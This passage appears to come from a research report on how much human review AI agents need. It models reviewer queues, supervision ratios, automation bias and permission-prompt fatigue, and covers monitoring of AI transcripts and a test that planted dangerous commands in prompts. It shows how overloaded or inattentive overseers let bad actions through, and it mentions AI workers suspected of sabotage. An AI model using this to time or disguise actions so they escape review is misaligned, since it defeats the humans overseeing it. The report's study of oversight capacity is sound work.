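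More accurate AI saves less review time than one might hope. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) divides review into identifying the kind of statement, judging it, and acting on the judgment. Naito argues that accuracy mainly reduces the time spent judging, largely because people check less carefully when errors are rare. Someone still has to act on each accepted result, for example by installing the patch.

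Putting more value into each approval helps only if review time doesn't grow in proportion. Bundling ten patches into one request saves no time if the engineer needs 150 minutes to review it instead of 15. In Liang's model, the human effort of specifying, checking and correcting always grows in proportion to the size of the task. In one pair of simulations, a more capable AI cut human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36 units, but a task twice as large still took about twice the effort.

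Liang states that this proportionality is an assumption and describes when it doesn't hold. One instruction may settle many smaller decisions, as when an engineer approves a type of repair once for all the company's laptops. Tests or formal proofs may let a computer do the checking. Liang argues that a person still has to specify what a correct result would be. A proof that a patch prevents a certain crash, for instance, doesn't establish whether a hospital should restart its servers tonight.

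### When growing output overtakes a fixed pool of reviewers

The same quantities show how long a given staff can keep up. Naito defines the load on reviewers as the number of outputs multiplied by the review time each one needs:

load = number of outputs × time per output

Proper review is possible only while the load is no larger than the reviewers' available time. Suppose 50 reviewers can each give 6.4 hours a day, or 320 hours in total, and they receive 640 actions a day at 15 minutes each. The load is 160 hours, so they have twice the capacity they need. If the load grows by a fraction *g* each year and capacity stays fixed, it overtakes capacity after this many years:

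*t* = ln(capacity / load today) / ln(1 + *g*)

If gated actions grow 30% a year, these reviewers will reach capacity in 2.6 years. But Li found that the capacity to run AI agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year. If gated actions grew that fast and review time stayed the same, the reviewers would reach capacity in five and a half months.

Adding reviewers gains little time when the number of actions grows this fast. Doubling the staff to 100 would gain another five and a half months. Hiring ten people a year instead would gain a little over three weeks. Review time per action would have to fall by 78% every year to offset the growth. Permanently cutting the load by 95%, say by letting most repairs go live without approval, would gain about two years, or 11.4 years at Naito's growth rate of 30%.

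Real growth may be less smooth than the formula assumes. Japan received 82,188 patent applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A jump of that size would overwhelm the 50 reviewers immediately. Naito calls the capacity constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, so the dates above illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts.

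The formula is most useful where anyone can submit work, which is one of Naito's conditions for the argument. Volunteer software maintainers are in that position because they can't control how many AI workers other people use to write patches. A company can stop adding AI workers to gated tasks when its reviewers have no spare capacity, and the date in the formula then marks when adding more would no longer increase the amount of approved work.

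The company may prefer to drop the review. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling while the cost of checking it rises, partly because expertise is scarce. It argues that this pushes organizations to deploy unchecked work instead of waiting. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, people already check only a small sample of what AI agents do. Its AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff review about 50 of them, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). These checks happen after the fact, so no AI worker is waiting for the result. Reading every flagged transcript, at 15 minutes each, would take about 780 full-time reviewers.

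## Measured ratios of supervisors to machines

One person has directed more than 100 robots in a field trial, and about 70 people at a time respond to requests for help from Waymo's 3,000 driverless cars. By contrast, experts took nearly two hours to check office work that an AI model had produced in under five minutes. These ratios differ more than a thousandfold, largely because the people were doing different jobs. The experts judged every result, while Waymo's staff only respond to requests for help, and the person directing the robots mostly gave general orders and watched.

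### Robot swarms and drones

The largest ratios come from OFFSET, a program on urban robot swarms run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes one of its systems, which the developers tested at five urban training ranges over four years. In one of the last trials, they tested whether a single operator could command more than 150 vehicles. The operator set mission objectives and did not steer the vehicles.

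Another team in the program, Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker, used physiological sensors to estimate the workload of a person commanding more than 100 ground and air robots. In their results, published in *Field Robotics* in 2023, the estimated workload often rose above the level they counted as overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander still completed the missions. Nobody approved each robot's actions. Checking 100 robots once, at 30 seconds each, would take 50 minutes.

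The ratios are lower when a person has to handle machines one at a time. In a simulation that Cummings and Guerlain published in 2007, one operator could redirect up to 12 cruise missiles in flight, because the missiles otherwise flew themselves. In Olsen and Wood's maze experiments, where people did much of the steering, the ratio was between 1.2 and 4.4 robots per person.

A DARPA contest in underground exploration came closer to review work. Each team could have one human supervisor, and *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team that designed its robots to need very little help. At the first field event, the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong type or location for objects they found, so the team concluded that quick human intervention was useful. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, until the team improved the interface.

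The ordinary American rules for commercial drones let a pilot fly only one at a time without a waiver. Part 108, a proposed set of rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight, would let a "flight coordinator" monitor several drones at once (Pilot Institute, *Part 108 explained*). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would judge proposals to fly multiple drones case by case (Flying, *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*). Operators of small fleets doing lower-risk work such as package delivery would need only a permit, which the agency could issue promptly (FAA, *Fact Sheet BVLOS*). The FAA sent the final rule to the White House for review on July 10, 2026, but the text was not yet public when Harrison (2026) wrote *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*.

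### Driverless cars

The best commercial figures come from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). In February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. The assistants wait in a pool for questions instead of watching the cars. A car sends a question when it meets something ambiguous, and an assistant usually answers within seconds. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime, and most of the time it resolves the question before anyone answers. It can also reject the advice.

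The figure of 43 cars per assistant on duty overstates how many cars each assistant covers, because the fleet includes cars that are parked or charging. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock also takes nearly 300 people working 40 hours a week, so Waymo has about ten cars per assistant on the payroll. Its cars give about 400,000 rides a week, or 34 for every hour an assistant is on duty. If each ride produced two questions that took 30 seconds each (invented figures), an assistant would be busy for 34 minutes an hour.

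Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving companies how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo also withheld its ratio of remote assistants to cars as confidential, but it published the two numbers needed to roughly estimate it.

The letters from Aurora and six other companies (2026) explain what the staff do. At May Mobility, they can approve driving choices outside a car's pre-approved behavior. Motional's cars come to a safe stop, propose a plan, and ask an agent to approve it or suggest another. These are small gated actions, but neither company gave a ratio. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026, after the cars had become better at avoiding them. This shows how better software can remove one type of request, though a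 falling share doesn't prove that the total fell.

Zoox, which runs robotaxis, monitors how busy its remote staff are. If they are overloaded, it can call in more people, move work to another center, or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Zoox may therefore run fewer robotaxis than it owns because it is short of staff. If nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's trucks, the truck is supposed to do something safe by itself, such as pull off the freeway.

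A remote assistant's quick answer can still be wrong. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car drove past a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. Regulators may also want more remote operators than the software needs. According to Human Progress, China long required roughly one remote operator for every three driverless cars, partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, but has since loosened the rule.

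### Military targeting

Targeting staff make decisions much more like the gated actions that defenders would face, but the published numbers rarely count individual approvals. The United States used Maven Smart System, an AI-based targeting and intelligence platform, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. That was ten times what had been possible before, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The entire force averaged about 42 targets an hour, but calculating a rate per person would require knowing how many people approved the targets.

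Breaking Defense (2025) reported that a 20-person team at Fort Bragg using Maven matched or exceeded the performance of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The military had long considered the 2003 cell a model of efficiency. The hundredfold reduction in staff covers the whole job of finding targets and preparing strikes. Much of that job is searching through images and reports, so the time per approval may have changed far less.

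One targeting officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that Maven had raised the number of targets they could sign off in an hour from 30 to 80, which cut the time for each from two minutes to 45 seconds. This is one person's estimate, and it covers agreeing with the software that something is a target, not ordering a strike. The same year, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that they had spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system marked as a target in Gaza, mainly to confirm that the target was male. At that speed an officer could approve 180 targets an hour, but such a limited check is not a proper review. The Israeli military disputed the officers' account.

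### Checking office work

OpenAI has measured how long it takes to judge finished work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected realistic tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing and law. Professionals reported needing an average of 404 minutes for each of the 220 tasks in the main test set. Experts in the same occupations took an average of 109 minutes to assess a model's version, or 27% as long.

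GPT-5 finished in about four and a half minutes, roughly 90 times as fast as the professionals, but the experts rated its work better than a human's only 39% of the time. Suppose a professional tries the model once, spends 109 minutes reviewing the result, and, if it isn't good enough, does the task by hand in 404 minutes. The average time is then 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, 1.12 times as fast as working alone. Asking the model again after each failure raises the speedup to 1.39. With GPT-4o, an older model whose work was rated better 12.5% of the time, repeated attempts would take more than twice as long as doing the task by hand.

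Later models fail less often, but this saves only the time spent redoing work. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that review limits the speedup to 3.6 times even if every result is usable, because the professional still spends 109 minutes reviewing and the model takes a few minutes to do the work.

One copy of GPT-5 running without a break would produce about 13 pieces of work an hour and need 24 experts who did nothing but check them, so one reviewer could support only about 0.04 copies. The ratio is higher when measured in human labor, since a full-time reviewer could check as much work as 3.7 professionals would produce.

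The 109 minutes may be too high for ordinary approvals, because the graders were comparing two or more versions of the same task, and Patwardhan and colleagues expect review to get faster as people become familiar with a task. But the graders weren't responsible for the consequences of their judgments. Separate graders judged that about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries would be catastrophic if used in real life, and the time calculation leaves out the harm from such mistakes.

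### Reviewing code written by agents

Good timings of code review are hard to find. The blogger rikngeek, in *The 2026 Agentic Coding Report Is Out*, cites data in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program), while review time rose 91%. The same figures appeared in a 2025 report by Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams.

The 91% increase could come mostly from waiting, since such records usually measure how long a change stays open, including the hours when nobody is looking at it. If reviewers spent 91% more working time on each change, with 98% more changes to review, their total work would have grown 3.8-fold. The comparison also doesn't show that AI caused the increase, since teams that adopt AI heavily may differ in other ways.

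A randomized trial by METR gives better evidence about the people who use the tools. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on 246 issues, some with AI and some without, and took 19% longer with it. Lijo reanalyzed the public data and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on the averaging method. Screen recordings showed that the developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. Their tools are now far out of date. The developers also took one issue at a time, so the trial didn't test running several agents at once.

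AI companies themselves report a shortage of reviewers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint there. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a team whose code came from Codex, the company's coding agent. As output grew, people's capacity to check its quality became the bottleneck. The team gave the agents access to the application's screens and logs so that they could test their own changes, and it handed nearly all code review to other agents. Because human review is now optional, the team's current output doesn't show how much code a person can approve.

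### How many agents people run at once

METR counted its own staff's agents in January 2026. Its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers 5,305 transcripts from seven technical employees using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. During the time when at least one main agent was running, six of the employees averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 running at once, and the heaviest user averaged at least 2.32. Including the subagents they started raised the highest average to 2.74.

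The heaviest user also had the largest estimated time saving. Across the seven people, the savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks they gave to Claude Code. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real benefit, partly because people use AI for work they would otherwise skip. In Anthropic's study of its own employees, for example, 8.6% of Claude Code tasks fixed small annoyances that staff said they would usually put off.

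OpenAI's staff run more agents. By June 2026, 28.6% of them regularly oversaw five or more at once and only 10.7% kept to a single workflow, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Vaughan, 2026), a summary of the company's data. Their median daily use was only 2.5 hours of agent work, equivalent to running about a third of an agent over an eight-hour day. At the 99th percentile it was 71 hours, equivalent to nearly nine agents. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* gives a similar figure of more than 60 hours for its heaviest users. These people were assigning and directing work, and the figures don't show how much of the output they checked.

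*Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* (jellyfishresearch) analyzes a month of Claude Code records from customers of an engineering analytics company. At their busiest, 84% of users ran one or two agents, and 4.7% ran four or more. Users ran several agents at once for only 6.1% of their active time, and even the heaviest users spent most of their time with one. The records don't count subagents or other companies' tools, and limited attention is only one possible explanation for the low numbers.

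Short tasks may be another. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. If the user then needed 45 seconds (an invented figure) to read the result and reply, Olsen and Goodrich's fan-out formula would give two agents per user. The very longest stretches nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, so a few users had much more time to attend to other agents.

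Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, but many users turn this off. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who have completed 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Experienced users are moving from approving actions beforehand to watching and stepping in, which lets one person run more agents but wouldn't be allowed for a gated action.

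Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Calculating the number of agents per person would also require the length of a session. Interventions are different from approvals, and staff might have stepped in less often but still had at least as much work to check at the end.

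Anthropic had Claude classify a separate sample of nearly a million actions that customers' agents took through its programming interface, such as running a command or sending a message. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If people had to approve only those, they would review one action in 125. But nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where agents make many small edits that are easy to undo. Defenders entering other people's machines could expect a larger share of irreversible actions, and they may need permission for reversible ones too.

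### Why the ratios differ

The table converts each case to machines, or running AI workers, per person on duty.

| Case | What the person did | Machines or AI workers per person |
|---|---|---|
| OFFSET swarm trials | Set objectives and watched | More than 100 |
| Waymo, February 2026 | Answered cars' questions | 43, counting the whole fleet |
| Simulated cruise missiles, 2007 | Redirected them in flight | Up to 12 |
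| China's earlier robotaxi rule | Stood by to help | About 3 |
| Maze robots (Olsen and Wood) | Steered | 1.2 to 4.4 |
| Officer using Maven, 2024 | Signed off each target | 80, if each AI worker proposed one target an hour |
| OpenAI staff, June 2026 | Assigned and directed work | 5 or more for 28.6% of staff |
| METR staff, January 2026 | Assigned and directed work | 1.05 to 2.32 |
| Claude Code users (jellyfishresearch) | Assigned and directed work | 1 or 2 at peak for 84% of users |
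| Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025 | Judged every finished result | 0.04 |

Much of the spread comes from differences in how often the machine needs a person and how long that person takes to decide. If each car needs a ten-second answer every ten minutes, the span formula gives 48 cars for a person who spends 80% of their time answering, which is close to Waymo's figure. If each answer took 15 minutes instead, the span would be about 0.5, so each car would need two people.

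The cost of an error affects how long a careful person should spend on each decision. Lijo models someone who checks a draft for as long as the checking is worth the time. Let *q* be the chance that the draft contains an error, *κ* the average time needed to find an error if there is one, *R* the time to repair it, and *c* the time it costs later if nobody catches it. The best checking time is:

checking time = *κ* × ln(*q* / *q*†), where *q*† = *κ* / (*c* − *R*)

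Here *q*† is the error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile. Suppose finding an error takes five minutes, repairing it takes ten, and missing it loses ten hours. Then *q*† is 0.85%, and a draft with a 10% chance of error is worth checking for about 12 minutes. The table shows the effect of changing one of these assumptions.

| Change | Best checking time |
|---|---|
| None | 12 minutes |
| The AI makes a tenth as many errors | Less than 1 minute |
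| Each error takes 20 minutes to find instead of 5 | 22 minutes |
| A missed error costs 100 hours instead of 10 | 24 minutes |

The model treats the error rate as known, but establishing it takes work. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. At GDPval's 109 minutes per review, the reviews would take 16 weeks of full-time work.

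People who overestimate the AI can supervise more AI workers because they check less of the work. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer. When Lijo told the model that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they actually did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. This is a reason to distrust a high ratio of machines to supervisors reported without an error rate, though the experiment doesn't show that people would behave as the model did. Overloaded reviewers can also become less accurate.

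A ratio for rare rescues therefore does not carry over to work where a person must approve every result. In the earlier example, each AI worker needed 7.5 minutes of review per hour. If a company assigned 43 such workers to one reviewer to match Waymo's ratio, the reviewer would receive 5.4 hours of work every hour. A hospital also remains open to attack while it waits for someone to approve a security patch, whereas a driverless car can pull over when nobody answers.

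## Delays and errors when reviewers are overloaded

A reviewer who receives 5.4 hours of work every hour can't keep up, but delays and errors start at much lower loads. Requests can wait for hours even when the reviewer has some free time, and people approve many bad actions even when they aren't rushed.

### Waiting for a reviewer

Suppose requests reach one reviewer at random moments, and each takes 15 minutes on average, some much less and some much more. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average wait before the reviewer starts on a request is:

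average wait = review time × utilization / (1 − utilization)

At 80% utilization the wait is 15 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 60 minutes, and at 95% it is 285 minutes, or nearly five hours. The reviewer has some free time in both cases but can't save it for later. When several requests arrive close together, they line up, and a reviewer with only three spare minutes an hour needs a long time to clear the line. If requests arrived exactly every 16 minutes and each took exactly 15, none would wait.

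Pooling reviewers shortens the wait because a request that can go to any of ten people waits only when all ten are busy. The table compares a single reviewer with ten who share one queue, using the standard formula for shared queues and the same 15-minute reviews.

| Utilization | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, ten sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 minutes | Under 10 seconds |
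| 80% | 60 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 90% | 135 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 95% | 285 minutes | 25 minutes |

Reviewers can share a queue only if they can decide the same requests. When the two engineers who know the old billing program are busy 80% of the time, requests to them wait an average of 27 minutes.

A defender who wants quick answers therefore has to leave reviewers idle part of the time. If the intruder moves to a new machine every five minutes and the defender wants the average wait to be no longer than that, a lone reviewer can be busy at most 25% of the time, while ten who share a queue can be busy about 84% of the time. The review then takes another 15 minutes. The reviewer in the earlier example, who supported 6.4 AI workers when busy 80% of the time, supports only two when busy 25% of the time.

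Attacks also bring requests in bursts. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026), a paper on alerts from intrusion detection software, attributes the most serious failures to sudden surges in volume rather than to background rates. Suppose ten reviewers can make 40 decisions an hour, and an attack adds 32 requests an hour for three hours. Without random variation, the backlog depends on how busy the reviewers were before the attack.

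| Utilization before the attack | Backlog after three hours | Time to clear it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36 requests | 1.8 hours |
| 80% | 72 requests | 9 hours |
| 95% | 90 requests | 45 hours |

The busiest team's backlog is 2.5 times as large as the half-idle team's but takes 25 times as long to clear, because the busiest team has capacity for only two extra requests an hour once the attack is over. A manager looking at an ordinary week would probably see the half-idle team as a waste of money.

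### Bartolucci and Vivo's model of reviewing AI drafts

The simple formula assumes that a request is finished once the reviewer has answered. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a queue in which mistakes come back as more work. In the model, a team either does each task by hand or has an AI draft it and reviews the draft. For a defender, a task could be a repair that an engineer writes or that an AI worker drafts for the engineer to check.

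The model starts with the chance that an error gets past a reviewer who spends *r* hours on a draft:

*p*(*r*) = *p*∞ + (*p*₀ − *p*∞) × e^(−*κr*)

Here *p*₀ is the chance that an error gets through with no review, and *p*∞ is the chance that remains however long the reviewer looks. The reviewer's skill, *κ*, determines how quickly the chance falls from *p*₀ to *p*∞ as review time increases. The first minutes of a review reduce it the most. Suppose *p*₀ is 32%, *p*∞ is 5% and *κ* is 2 (invented values). Half an hour of review cuts the chance to 15%, a full hour cuts it to 9%, and a second hour cuts it only to 5.5%.

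An error that gets through returns to the same team later, perhaps as a complaint or a broken system. If fixing it takes *R* hours, the draft uses *r* hours of human time when all goes well and *r* + *R* when it doesn't. With *μ* as the average of *R*, the average human time per AI-drafted task is:

*τ*_A = *r* + *p*(*r*) × *μ*

In Bartolucci and Vivo's main example, review takes half an hour and 15% of drafts contain an error that gets through it. An AI-drafted task takes 0.85 hours on average, which implies that each of these errors takes about 2 hours and 20 minutes to fix. Doing the task by hand takes one hour, so the AI saves 15% of the team's time on average. But the time per task varies more with AI drafts, which take either half an hour or several hours, while work by hand nearly always takes about an hour.

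That variation affects the queue. For tasks that arrive at random, the average wait is:

average wait = *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²) / 2 × *m* / *C*

In this formula, *ρ* is utilization, *m* is the average human time per task including later fixes, and *C* is the hours of attention the team can supply per hour. *c*² measures how much the time varies from task to task (it is the variance divided by the square of the mean). When *c*² and *C* both equal 1, the formula reduces to the simple one. If every task took the same time, *c*² would be zero and the waits would be half as long. Arrivals that come in bursts lengthen the waits by replacing the 1 in (1 + *c*²) with a larger number. If that number were 4, the one-hour wait at 80% utilization would become two and a half hours.

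In the example, *c*² is 0.10 for work by hand and 1.25 for AI drafts. The effect on waiting depends on how many tasks arrive.

| Tasks per hour | Average wait, by hand | Average wait, AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 0.76 | 1.75 hours | 1.75 hours |
| 0.9 | 5 hours | 3.1 hours |

With few tasks, the AI drafts lengthen the queue even though each one takes less human time on average, because everything behind an occasional long repair has to wait. With many tasks, the team working by hand is close to its limit, and saving 15% of its time matters more than the added variation. Bartolucci and Vivo derive the exact condition. Writing H for work by hand, A for AI drafts and *λ* for the number of tasks arriving per hour, AI drafts shorten the wait only if:

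(1 + *c*_A²) / (1 + *c*_H²) < (*τ*_H / *τ*_A)² × (1 − *λτ*_A / *C*) / (1 − *λτ*_H / *C*)

The left side is the increase in variation, and the right side is the largest increase that the time savings can offset. In the example, the left side is 2.05. At 0.5 tasks per hour the right side is 1.59, so the queue gets longer, and at 0.9 tasks per hour it is 3.25, so the queue gets shorter. The wait is shortest when AI is used for either all of the tasks or none of them. If switching one task to AI shortens the wait, switching all of them shortens it most, though this holds only when the tasks are all alike.

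The harm is smaller than the table may suggest, because the table counts only the wait before the team begins a task. At 0.5 tasks per hour, waiting and work together take about 93 minutes with or without AI, and the AI route loses no more than about a minute in total at any arrival rate. Errors that were rarer but took longer to fix would add more delay. The example shows that saving time per task doesn't guarantee a shorter queue, but it gives little reason to expect a large loss.

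The condition for rescuing an overloaded team matters more to defenders. If tasks arrive faster than the team can do them by hand, the queue grows without end. AI drafts can stop this only if they take less human time than work by hand, counting both the review and the later fixes. The team must also send a large enough share of its tasks to the AI:

share sent to AI > (*λτ*_H − *C*) / (*λ* × (*τ*_H − *τ*_A))

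At 1.1 tasks per hour, the team in the example has to send more than 61% of its tasks to the AI to keep up. Above 1.18 tasks per hour, even sending all of them isn't enough. An AI that saves 15% of human time therefore lets the team handle 18% more tasks, no matter how quickly the AI writes the drafts.

Bartolucci and Vivo warn that a team can appear to pass this test by leaving other people to deal with its mistakes. If an engineer approves a faulty patch, the engineer's own queue looks healthy even while the hospitals that installed it spend days recovering.

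These results come from a mathematical model that Bartolucci and Vivo did not test on people or fit to a real workplace. They assumed the shape of the miss curve and chose the numbers to illustrate the effect. The model treats the whole team as one reviewer who works *C* times as fast. It also assumes that nobody places errors deliberately, which is doubtful if defenders suspect their own AI workers of sabotage.

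### Why busy reviewers check less

So far the reviewer has spent the same time on every draft. In the second part of the model, the reviewer glances at a draft, estimates the chance *π* that it contains an error, and decides how long to check. Each hour of checking costs *θ*, because other requests wait in the meantime, and an error that gets through costs *K*. The reviewer picks the time *r* that minimizes the total:

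*θr* + *Kπ* × e^(−*κr*)

The best choice is to skip every draft whose risk is below *θ* / (*κK*), and to check the others for this long:

*r* = (1/*κ*) × ln(*κKπ* / *θ*)

This has the same form as Lijo's formula for checking time. Bartolucci and Vivo add that *θ* rises as the queue gets longer, because an hour of checking then delays more people. Suppose a missed error wastes ten hours, *κ* is 2, and a draft has a 20% chance of being wrong. When the queue is short and *θ* is 1, the reviewer skips drafts with less than a 5% chance of error and checks this one for 42 minutes, which leaves a 5% chance that an error remains. When the queue is long and *θ* is 3, the reviewer skips drafts with less than a 15% chance of error and checks this one for less than nine minutes, which leaves a 15% chance.

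In this model, a reviewer checks less because that is the right decision given how many other requests are waiting, not because of fatigue or carelessness. Telling reviewers to be more diligent would not solve the problem, since they need fewer requests or more colleagues.

Bartolucci and Vivo also considered riskier drafts with the number of tasks held constant. Riskier drafts take longer to check and need more repairs, so the queue grows and *θ* rises. In their example, the reviewer goes from skipping drafts with a risk below 11% to skipping those below 33%, and so becomes less strict as the drafts get worse. An attack could both add tasks and make drafts riskier, by bringing more requests and stranger ones. It could also make mistakes more harmful, which would raise *K* and make the reviewer stricter. If *K* tripled along with *θ*, the reviewer would skip the same drafts as before.

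Reviewers at one software company behaved much as the model predicts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, while management was telling them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed changes grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that software reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

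The extra load may not be the only cause, because the company was deliberately handing reviews to software during the same period. The lighter review also did no obvious harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and after AI-written changes, bug fixes did not increase more than new features did. He and colleagues note that these measures miss many defects and can't rule out slower damage. The lack of obvious harm could also mean that much of the earlier review had never been catching serious errors.

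Developers elsewhere said in interviews and a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) that the volume of AI-written changes, and authors who don't take responsibility for them, led to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Of those surveyed, 31% said that at least half the time they found problems the author should have caught. More respondents said that code duplicating something the program already did had become more common since AI arrived (39%) than said it had become less common (26%).

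### What reviewers miss when they have time

In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, reviewers know how risky a draft is, but real reviewers often don't. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

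Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This fits the idea that reviewers miss fewer defects when they spend longer, but part of the difference is probably time spent repairing the defects they found. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Seeing the agent fail seemed to make people more careful, though only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a task the agent had done correctly came in between. These counts are too small to rely on.

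One reason people miss such errors is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

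| Radiologists | When the AI rating was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists did much worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The AI was simulated and erred in 12 of 40 cases, which makes it worse than one a hospital would be likely to use. The radiologists saw the suggestion before making up their own minds. An engineer asked to approve a finished patch is in the same position.

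A second reason is that people overlook things they rarely see. In a classic experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Training does not remove the problem, since radiologists and airport screeners also miss rare targets, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that fewer than 1% of the cases these professionals examine contain a target. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

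More time may not help with rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to reduce the misses, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one worked. It mixed in bursts of images with many targets and told people how they had done, but it also caused more false alarms. After testing 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. If a reviewer's attention has drifted, extra time helps little. Bartolucci and Vivo's model holds *κ* fixed, but if this explanation is right, *κ* would be lower when errors are rare.

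As better AI workers make errors rarer, reviewers will probably miss a larger share of those that remain, but the total number missed still falls. At Wolfe's rates, reviewers checking 10,000 requests would miss 350 of 5,000 errors when half the requests are bad, and 30 of 100 when 1% are. Those rates come from searching pictures, which is different from reading code, so there is no reason to expect the same percentages in code review.

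### Security alerts and permission prompts

Security analysts have to find rare attacks among a heavy load of alerts. Detection software monitors a company's network and raises an alert when something looks suspicious, and an analyst decides whether the alert is real. Suppose a network has 100,000 events a day and ten are attacks. If the software flags 99% of attacks and only 1% of harmless events, analysts get about ten real alerts and 1,000 false ones. At five minutes each, checking them all takes 84 hours a day, and 99% of that time goes to false alarms. Because attacks are so rare, even very accurate software can produce mostly false alarms.

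Analysts call the result *alert fatigue*. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on the subject, includes a formal definition. One part of it is the accuracy an analyst has lost since the start of the shift:

loss = accuracy at the start of the shift − accuracy now

An organization has alert fatigue when this loss, or another measure such as the false alarm rate, exceeds what the organization can tolerate. To set a sensible limit on reviewers' daily load, a defender would have to measure how this loss grows over a shift spent approving AI actions.

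Permission prompts for coding agents come closest to such a measurement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they do object when they read something closely, though a rejected plan may be unhelpful rather than dangerous.

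Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command to see whether they would notice. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so they were not especially hard to recognize. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

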